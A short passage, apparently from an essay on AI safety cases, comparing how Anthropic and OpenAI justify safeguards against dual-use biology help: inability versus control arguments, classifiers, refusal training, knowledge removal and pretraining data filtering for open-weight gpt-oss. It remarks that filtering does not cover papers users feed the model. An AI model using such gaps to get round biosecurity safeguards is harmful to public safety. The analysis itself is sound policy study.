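Anthropic's more recent statements emphasize other safeguards. WDBO, a Florida radio station, quotes a report in which Anthropic makes an inability argument for its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, saying they were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance for its current models, and it has instead restricted a wide range of dual-use biology queries. In safety-case terms, the company has moved from inability towards control.

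None of these statements bases a safety claim on filtering alone. Anthropic's post about GRAM says companies currently limit access to dual-use capabilities with classifiers and refusal training, and presents removing knowledge as a possible way to limit access more robustly. The OpenAI statement is the hardest to assess because gpt-oss users can run the model without OpenAI's classifiers. For them, filtering is one of the few safeguards that come with the weights, and it does not apply to papers they give the model.
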